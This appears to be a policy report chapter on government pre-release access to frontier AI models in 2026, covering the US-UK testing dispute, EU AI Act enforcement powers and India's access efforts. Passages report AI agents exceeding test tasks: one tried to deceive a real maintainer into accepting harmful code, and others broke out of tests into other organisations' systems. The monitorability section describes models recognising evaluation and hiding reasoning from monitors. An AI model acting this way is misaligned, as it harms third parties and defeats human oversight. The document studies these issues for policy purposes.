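On 1 September, Anthropic introduced its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with looser safeguards for work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both models says that direct access to Mythos 5.1 is limited to vetted users, and cites outside testing by METR. Only US organisations could get Mythos 5.1 at first, although Anthropic said it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, which Jones describes as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

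AISI could still have used Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer, but Fable's safeguards block much of the work involved in testing dangerous abilities. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision caused concern in the British government. In public, the Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to collaborate closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

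The cause became clearer three weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Two days before the report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts Anthropic's launch as the second time in a month that the company had withheld a model from AISI. Politico reported more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far.

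### The American reason

A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to go first because "they're American companies", and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model. The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

The United States has sensible reasons to control foreign testing. A model that is good at finding software weaknesses will find them in the systems that American agencies, banks and hospitals use. If US agencies test it first, they can repair some of those weaknesses before more people have the model or know what it found. The United States also has legal authority over the companies, and its government would take much of the blame if a model leaked from a foreign laboratory.

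Testing had also become dangerous in itself. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, says the request followed a series of incidents, one of which AISI had caused. In July AISI ran cyber tests in which it deliberately gave AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Agents overstepped their task in 10 of the 122 runs, by Ticong's count, and Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. One agent used invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber tests, and the suspension was still in force when Politico published its story. The official is not reported to have mentioned the incident, but it would have given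 Washington a fair reason to ask how safely its partners handled American models.

These arguments justify letting US agencies go first, but not leaving AISI out until after a release. The institute works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and British and American organisations run much of the same software, so both countries could repair a weakness that AISI found early. A general fear of cyberattacks does not explain the delay for Mythos 5.1 either. AISI had tested Mythos 5 although the United States had restricted that model to selected American organisations. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose cyber abilities OpenAI rated "critical", in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. The official's account of a consistent policy could still be true if US agencies had finished with those two models before AISI began. But then the delay needs another explanation,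 and neither Anthropic nor the White House has given one.

Testing after the United States is a bigger disadvantage than it seems, because the period for testing before a release is already short. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and in September 2026 Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 only three weeks after Mythos 5.1. At that pace, a few extra days of American testing could use up all the time a second government would have had.

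### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters, in a report carried by the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), interpreted the change as a softer American position on international work on AI safety. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Ten days earlier, AISI had announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing after tightening its security. This may have contributed to the reversal, although nobody has publicly connected the two.

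Better evidence that access had returned came on 2 December, when AISI published results from its pre-release testing of several models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to the model it had missed. For at least one experiment, AISI had a version of Mythos with the safeguards switched off. In practice, Britain had regained the kind of access it had before September, though it had no more right to it than before.

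### Models that consider whether they are being tested

The December work was about monitorability, which AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines as how well monitors can catch a particular AI system. A monitor is often another AI model that reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the full report, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

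The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less reasoning once it told them a monitor was watching.

A model can raise the question of whether it is being tested, decide that the situation is probably real, and carry on as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in 96% of runs. For Anthropic's narrower measure, investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then scored how far any awareness of being tested had influenced a choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the audit transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for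 Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, readers know they should have less confidence in the safety findings, but not how much less.

A model that breaks into a system during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it suspected it was being tested, but a failure may now mean that the model held back. Tests of conduct are the least reliable, because good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is only weak evidence of how it will behave with a customer.

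In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the July incident in simulation to find out why the model had attacked real people. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model writes that it is in a simulation.

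Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to detect whether it suspects it is being tested. The AISI tests found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could do this only with problems that would take about six minutes. A model with this ability might also recognise a test without mentioning it. To check, a tester needs tools that read the model's internal states and the developer's permission to use them. Many states could hope for query access at most. Results from query access were already poor evidence that a model is safe, and they become weaker evidence as models get better at recognising tests.

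### What states with less influence can expect

Few states have advantages like Britain's. It belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, its testers have years of experience, and the developers have benefited from their findings. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust". Even so, a request with no legal force was enough to interrupt Britain's access, and Britain had no agreement under which it could object.

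Britain got its access back within weeks of the request becoming public. A smaller state in the same position would have found that harder, because it would have less to offer the developers or Washington and reporters would be less likely to notice the loss. Governments that rely on AISI's published results had no part in the dispute, but it left them without a British pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.1.

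Voluntary access has one advantage. Anthropic gave AISI unfinished systems and internal security information because it expected something useful in return, while a company forced to cooperate might hand over only the minimum. This is a reason to keep cooperation informal where it works well, but it does little for a government that no developer has invited, or that cannot afford a team good enough to interest one.

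### What a written guarantee would have to contain

The events of 2026 suggest several terms for an agreement that could survive a change of policy. First, the United States would have to be a party and give named foreign testers a standing exemption from export controls. A contract with Anthropic alone would not have preserved access on 12 June, because the company had to obey its own government.

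The agreement would also have to define which models it covers. A right to test models before their public release would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic never released to the public. A safer rule would start the right when the developer first plans to give a model to any outside customer. The agreement should also cover later versions sold under the same name and each configuration of a model, since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were one model with different safeguards.

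The United States could keep its right to test first if its review had a deadline. The agreement might guarantee the second tester a fixed number of working days before release, and delay the release if the American review overran. Developers would dislike this because they can lose their lead over competitors in a few weeks. Testing by both governments at the same time would be quicker, but the United States would lose the head start it wants in repairing systems.

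A guarantee of access would need to define the depth of access just as precisely, because one that a developer could satisfy with an ordinary customer account would add almost nothing. Testers would need versions of the model with the safeguards switched off, and they would need to see its unedited reasoning. Because models now so often suspect that they are being tested, testers would also need a way to examine the model's internal states, which the developer could provide remotely.

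Publication can also depend on a company's restraint. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future, after an announcement by Anthropic about independent evaluators. But a government could not base its policy on such findings if a foreign company might suppress the next ones. A guarantee would have to list the only permissible grounds for withholding text, such as attack instructions or trade secrets, and let the evaluator tell readers when text has been removed.

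In return, the testing state would have to accept security rules. After its incident, AISI tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of its tests and reconsidered how it designs them, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. Washington could reasonably ask the same of any other country. Many would struggle to comply because they have no comparable agency to help them.

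The American government alone decided when the June directive and the September request ended. No American government is likely to give up the power to suspend access in an emergency, but an agreement could make that power harder to use casually. It could require written reasons and an end date, after which access would resume unless the government renewed the suspension. It could also give testers extra time to make up for the days they had lost.

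The remaining difficulty is giving the United States a reason to sign. Britain can offer intelligence cooperation and a testing team that has already improved American products, while most states would be asking for access as a favour. A large enough market also provides leverage, which the European Union has used to require access by law.

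## The European Union's legal power to demand model access

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Britain's institute tests models when developers invite it to, but the AI Office can order a developer to provide access for testing, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

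### From a request to a fine

Under *Article 91* of the Act, the European Commission can first ask a developer for the records that the Act requires it to keep, or for any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The office can also test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* permits an evaluation if the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, a risk from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by issuing an alert. Before an evaluation, the office must consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and the Commission must give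 the developer its reasons and a deadline for providing access.

The Act is vague about the depth of access. It mentions APIs, the interfaces through which software sends queries to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This would let testers look inside a model for signs that it is distinguishing tests from ordinary use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the testers' work, which prevents the developer from seeing the tests and training its next model to pass them.

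The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them from the scientific panel, from a list drawn up after an open call, or through public procurement. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer under test or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Reviewing these contracts covers some of the past consulting that critics say the AEF-1 standard misses. It may also narrow the choice of experts, because groups such as METR gained much of their experience by testing models under agreements with developers.

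After an evaluation, the Commission can require changes under Article 93. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), said that the Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk, and that in extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request properly, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a measure under Article 93. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's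 Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The obligations on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models on the market before the obligations began, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The detailed rules on access came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

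In between, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but did not change the August powers, according to a law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's text of the Act, current to 27 July 2026, marks the omnibus's changes and shows none in Articles 91, 92 or 101. If anything, the AI Office gained responsibilities, since the Commission lists more centralised oversight of systems built on general-purpose models as one of the omnibus's aims.

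The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received letters, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency.

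In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. It had found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. More questions followed in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they covered the number of incidents, the effects in the EU, what the companies had changed since, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

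The Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). But a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. There is no public record of the Commission ordering access to any model under Article 92 or imposing a fine under Article 101. Its right to see weights and internal states is stronger on paper than anything Britain has, but it remains untested.

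### Whether the right covers models before release

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Article 92 does not mention release, and other parts of the law make it doubtful that the Commission has a general right to access models before deployment.

The Act exempts research, and a developer could argue that an unreleased model is still research. The summer's incidents, in which models escaped from testing environments, raise the same question. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers such escapes, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute it. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.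 If the Commission pursues that theory and the courts accept it, the Commission would have more power over models before their release.

The Commission has one power it can use before a launch, which is to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage. It can do this before opening formal proceedings, and needs only a prima facie finding (one based on first appearances) that the developer has broken the Act. A developer facing such an order would have a strong reason to let the office test the model. But the Commission would need evidence of a breach first, so it could not use this power to test every new model routinely.

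Even where the right clearly applies, the procedure is slow for an industry that releases new models only weeks apart. The office has to ask for documents or identify a systemic risk, consult the Board, justify its request and wait for access. An evaluation that starts when one model launches might well finish after the next one has launched.

### The office's staff and its access to Mythos

The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. That is about one person for each company it wrote to in August, and the team also has to read the replies and prepare legal cases. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. In April 2026, Politico reported that some AI Office officials considered the office understaffed and too low in the EU hierarchy to handle a major crisis.

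In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three civil society groups say that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Until the EU fixes this shortage, the Commission may struggle to recognise a false answer, even though it can punish a developer for giving one.

The restricted models of 2026 showed how much the EU depended on developers' consent. Britain's institute published its evaluation of Mythos Preview in April. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the AI Office would not tell reporters at the time whether it had access, and Germany's cybersecurity agency had discussed the model with Anthropic but could not test it. In May the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not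 produced access. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier as promising that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once the August powers began.

OpenAI offered the Commission its own restricted cyber model that month, and The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that the AI Office was among those to receive it. Competition between developers can therefore give officials access they have failed to negotiate, although the developer still chooses which model to share.

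Anthropic agreed around the end of May to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that this access was to come through Project Glasswing. The two sides then had to agree on terms and a secure way of working, as Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes, and the American export ban intervened in June. The Commission confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, in a statement carried by The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Nine days earlier, Anthropic had introduced Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. ENISA had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

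The Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and did not cite any order under the AI Act. ENISA is also separate from the AI Office, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that it is allowed to use the model only for defence. The Next Web is therefore generous in treating the access as one of the first examples of the Act working as intended. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration ENISA received. The August powers may have encouraged Anthropic to finish the negotiations, but the Commission has not said whether they did.

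To improve the EU's capacity, the Commission and ENISA are preparing a blueprint for access to advanced models. It includes a secure testing platform, built with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, that they aim to have ready by the end of 2026. Without such a platform, the right to request a model's weights would be hard to use safely.

### Which other states could copy the law

Any parliament could pass a version of Articles 91, 92 and 101 of the EU's AI Act, but whether developers complied would depend mostly on how much they would lose by leaving that country's market.

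Suppose a developer earns 20% of its worldwide turnover in one large market and 0.2% in a small country, and both have copied the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover. In the large market, the fine equals less than two months of the developer's local sales, so it would probably stay and either pay or comply. In the small country, the fine equals 15 years of local sales. A developer that took the threat seriously would withdraw its product, or delay its launch there until the test results no longer mattered to anyone else. A lower fine would remove that reason to leave, but the developer could then refuse access and pay the fine.

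A developer's withdrawal also hurts the country it leaves. Local companies would lose a tool that their foreign competitors have, and security teams would lose help finding weaknesses that attackers elsewhere might already be exploiting. A government that needs the model more than the developer needs that country's customers is in a poor position to threaten a ban. Large economies such as India, Japan or Brazil are in a better position than most, though none has a market as rich as the EU's.

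The EU's large market gives it no leverage over a product that the developer does not sell there, and after June 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to approved organisations, nearly all of them American. The EU also cannot override the developer's own government. If an order like the June export ban coincided with an evaluation, the Commission could threaten a fine, but the company would break American law by granting access. According to The Next Web, the United States also increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade dispute, and the Commission has agreed to cut back parts of the Act to help European companies compete. A smaller country would find such pressure harder to resist.

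More states could afford to copy only the power to request information and ask for the safety documents that the developer has already prepared for Brussels. This would add little to the developer's costs, so it would have little reason to leave. The government would still be taking the developer's word for the contents, but it would have more to question than a press release. It could not count on getting the Commission's findings, because Article 92 does not oblige the Commission to publish them and the Commission's experts are bound by confidentiality.

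### Legislating as a group

The EU is the best evidence that smaller states can legislate jointly. Malta or Estonia could not have imposed these terms alone. Because the Act applies across all 27 member states, a developer that leaves one over a testing dispute still faces the same terms in the rest.

Another group of countries would have to reproduce that feature, which would be difficult. If ten countries passed similar laws but each kept its own regulator, a developer could offer early access to whichever government agreed not to enforce its law, and the others would face pressure to do the same. The group would need one regulator with the power to order access and impose fines, and its members would have to accept that they might all lose a product at once over a dispute in which some had no interest. EU members had decades of common market law and a common court before they accepted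 such an arrangement. Most other regional groups have neither on that scale.

Twenty poor countries may have more people than the EU but still have little influence over a developer, because they provide a small share of its revenue. They would have more influence if one large economy joined them, but that country would then expect to dominate the regulator. A group could start with a smaller step, buying AI for government use only from developers that give a joint testing team access. A developer that refused would lose the public contracts but could still sell to everyone else, so neither side would risk the whole market.

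For states close to the EU, joining its system may be more realistic than building their own. The Commission marked its regulation on access as relevant to the European Economic Area, the arrangement through which Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt much of the EU's market law. Such states can benefit from the EU's leverage over access, but they have no vote on its laws.

Member states have a vote and sit on the Board that the office must consult, but they do not run the evaluations. An official in Lisbon would still rely on findings from Brussels, though Portugal helps govern the institution that produces them and can press it for an explanation in a way that it could not press Anthropic or the White House.

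## India's search for model access and a testing institute of its own

India should have more influence over AI developers than most non-leading states. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) cites industry estimates that it is Anthropic's second-largest market by consumption. But in late 2026 India still had no AI law like the EU's, and its government had not finished setting up an institute to test models. Since April it had also been asking Washington and Anthropic for access to Mythos. It got access before the institute was ready, although it wanted the model for a purpose other than testing.

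### An institute without a legal form

The government was planning an AI Safety Institute by 2024. A parliamentary answer from that December (Rajya Sabha, 2024) records a consultation with companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about the institute's scope and operation. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) officially announced the institute at the end of January 2025. It placed the institute inside the IndiaAI Mission, the government's five-year AI programme. Under its "hub and spoke" design, universities, research bodies and private companies would join a central hub and take up projects under the mission's Safe and Trusted AI programme. Later that year the government invited organisations to express interest in setting up the institute, according to Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*.

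A network like this is cheap to start because the researchers already have jobs and laboratories. It is less suited to testing a new model in the few days before launch. A university team with a grant to study privacy has no duty to drop that work when a developer offers access, and a developer would hesitate to share an unreleased model with a dozen campuses. A hub with its own testers and secure computers could solve both problems.

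Official and press accounts differ on whether the institute exists. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already operating. In September, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) said the government had established it. But on 1 October an opinion article, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), argued as if India had none. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that six days later Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said the mission had 13 safety projects and would add more after the institute was formally constituted.

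Shrivastava helps run the programme that hosts the institute, so his account deserves the most weight. The most likely explanation is that the network existed as a set of funded projects but was not yet a separate organisation 20 months after the announcement. Without separate status, it may be unable to hire permanent testers or sign a confidentiality agreement with a developer. It would also struggle to meet Adan and colleagues' condition of institutional continuity.

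### Thirteen projects and a complaint about benchmarks

The mission chose its safety projects in two rounds. The first produced eight, on subjects such as reducing bias, protecting privacy, auditing algorithms and "machine unlearning", or making a model forget part of what it learned in training. In the second, the mission selected five from more than 400 proposals (Press Information Bureau, 2025). According to LatestLY's *IndiaAI selects 5 projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI ecosystem*, some of these five detect faked voices, video or signatures, one looks for gender bias in language models for agriculture, and another develops tools for penetration testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weak points.

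In October Mayank Vatsa, an AI researcher at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur, told Business Standard that India had failed to produce "a single AI safety benchmark till date". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. IIT Jodhpur leads one of the deepfake projects and, according to SuperKalam's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), also works on unlearning, but neither project is a benchmark.

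The complaint is too strong if taken literally. In 2024 a team led from IIT Bombay published IndiBias, a benchmark in English and Hindi that measures bias about caste, religion, gender and other characteristics. It gives a model pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype, and checks to which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. India's safety programme treats bias as a safety problem, so IndiBias should count. A member of parliament told a United Nations committee in October that India has also developed a framework for judging the trustworthiness of military AI, according to Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation*. The framework consists of principles such as reliability and transparency, and it would need tasks and scores to be a benchmark.

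The complaint is much more convincing for the frontier-model risks that worry governments. None of the 13 projects focuses on whether a model can break into a network or help someone build a weapon. The penetration-testing project comes closest, but it studies how attackers can break a model, not what the model can do to others. Vatsa also said that none of the models in use are tested on benchmarks developed independently in India. This matters more than the number of benchmarks, because if foreign developers ignore an Indian test, India still has no say in designing the tests behind the findings it receives.

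India has practical reasons to want its own tests. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told Business Standard that tests of foreign models need to account for Indian languages, regional accents, caste and religion. International joint tests have included Indian languages, but a foreign tester is unlikely to check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in Hindi would answer it in Bhojpuri.

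### India's request for access to Mythos

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, India was not on the first list. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman said that the IT ministry was talking to the US administration, Anthropic and organisations already testing the model, according to cioNetworks' *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026). The government also wanted Anthropic to host its Claude models in India. Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* (2026) reports that officials did not want banks, telecoms and other critical services to depend on computers under foreign jurisdiction.

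The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, proposed a tougher approach in *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*. It recommended using foreign companies' large technology offices in India as leverage for early access. The government seems to have relied on negotiation instead, while it prepared for the model's effects. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported in May that officials and companies were checking some of the country's most sensitive financial and government software. The companies included Infosys, which makes the widely used Finacle banking system.

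In early June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. NDTV (2026) reported that India was among these countries, though Anthropic did not name the Indian members. The American export ban followed. Aryan's *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* (2026) reports that Indian agencies had briefly used Anthropic's latest models before losing access. The United States first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to IANS's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). Indian users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but according to Gupta, Mythos 5 remained limited to the original Glasswing participants.

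S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, confirmed that month that India was negotiating with Washington to join Glasswing. In the meantime, the national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, set up a "war room" where it used other AI models to find and fix software flaws. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reports that Krishnan called this a dry run for Mythos.

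Press reports differ on how good the substitutes were. Gupta quotes Krishnan telling a conference that they were 60–70% as capable as Mythos. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), reporting from the same conference, has him saying that existing models could carry out 60–70% of the testing exercise. The difference matters because a model could complete most of a checklist and still miss the few flaws that only a stronger model would find, and those may be the most dangerous ones. Neither report explains where the figure came from.

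Indian experts also objected to the terms on which India was seeking access. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should not settle for "discretionary access" and should seek the treatment that allies get, or at least a transparent scheme for trusted partners. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the company AI&Beyond, warned that case-by-case approval could turn access into a bargaining tool. An informal American request interrupted Britain's testing in September, which supports both arguments.

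CERT-In got access to Mythos in the autumn. On 3 November, ministry sources told the Press Trust of India that CERT-In would begin experimenting with the model, but slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". It would first try to understand the model's capabilities, uses and risks, according to the report, which the Free Press Journal ran as *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). The sources did not explain the caution further. One plausible reason is that using Mythos on government software may require sending the code to a foreign company's servers, which Indian officials had wanted to avoid in the spring. Another is that a model able to find a flaw can usually help someone exploit it.

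### Testing software with a model, and testing the model

CERT-In's access to Mythos does not make India an evaluator of the model. When the agency uses Mythos to look for flaws in software, engineers check whether each reported flaw is real and repair the real ones. The exercise succeeds if the software ends up safer. If Mythos finds nothing, CERT-In cannot tell whether the code is sound, the instructions were poor or the model was not good enough.

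To evaluate a model, a tester starts with tasks whose answers it knows. AISI designed The Last Ones itself, so it could count the steps each model completed and compare the models. Asking a model to inspect banking software also reveals little about its conduct, because the task gives it no particular occasion to misbehave. AISI tests conduct separately.

The two activities do overlap. If Mythos finds a serious flaw that human experts had missed for years, CERT-In has direct evidence of the model's ability and need not rely on Anthropic's claims. The agency could also turn its repair work into a modest evaluation. Its engineers could collect 100 flaws that they had already found but never published, since published ones might be in the models' training data. They could then give the same code to Mythos and the substitute models, with the same instructions and token limit. If Mythos found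 60 flaws and the best substitute found 40, the result would support Krishnan's 60–70% figure, at least for that kind of code.

Such a comparison would still come after Anthropic had released the model to its partners, and it would cover only one kind of ability. India would need deeper access to test for misconduct. Neither Anthropic nor the ministry has published the terms of CERT-In's access. Europe's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is in a similar position, since it can reportedly use Mythos 5 only for defence.

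### India's objection to rules made by two countries

In late September Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents. They also agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits, with another round of talks planned for November. Shrivastava, who described India as one of the leaders of the Global South, responded on 7 October that AI safety rules should come from a consultation including India and other countries, not from the two leading powers alone.

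The agreement that Business Standard describes did not itself create rules for other countries. The Indian concern is that if the two governments that can examine the most capable models agree on which incidents are serious, their definitions could become the standard before anyone else has joined the discussion. India had already taken a similar position in July at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, said there that the dialogue must take place at the United Nations, according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). Singh added that the Global South must first close its capacity gaps to take part meaningfully.

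Shrivastava did not dispute the findings about risk, and in the same remarks cited Mythos and the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as reasons AI needs proper regulation. India had tested neither the model nor the agents. At least in this case, an Indian official accepted foreign accounts of the danger and objected to being left out of the response. An Indian testing institute would not resolve that objection by itself, but it would give Indian negotiators their own evidence to bring to the talks.

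### The missing consultation paper

India's own rules are still at an early stage. The governance guidelines the IT ministry issued in November 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and sectoral regulators. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had concluded that AI's risks warranted a law, months after the government had said it did not need one covering all sectors. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).

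The consultation paper did not appear that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models. That reason has some merit, because a paper written in October would have missed the news about AI and encryption in early December. But new models now appear every few weeks, so the ministry may never publish if it waits for developments to slow.

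Officials have said that the paper will deal with AI safety, deepfakes and a "human-first approach". Those descriptions do not include a power to demand access to models like the one the European Commission has. The ministry sources who spoke about CERT-In in November also preferred to let regulators of critical sectors set tighter rules, because strict rules from the ministry would affect everyone. A telecoms or banking regulator can control how companies use a model, but it would find it hard to make an American developer provide access for testing.

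### Money, skills, access or priority

The IndiaAI Mission has plenty of money but spends very little of it on safety. The budget appears in a parliamentary report, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). (A crore is ten million.)

| Part of the mission | Five-year budget (₹ crore) | Share of total |
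|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 19% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Whole mission, including parts not listed here | 10,371.92 | 100% |

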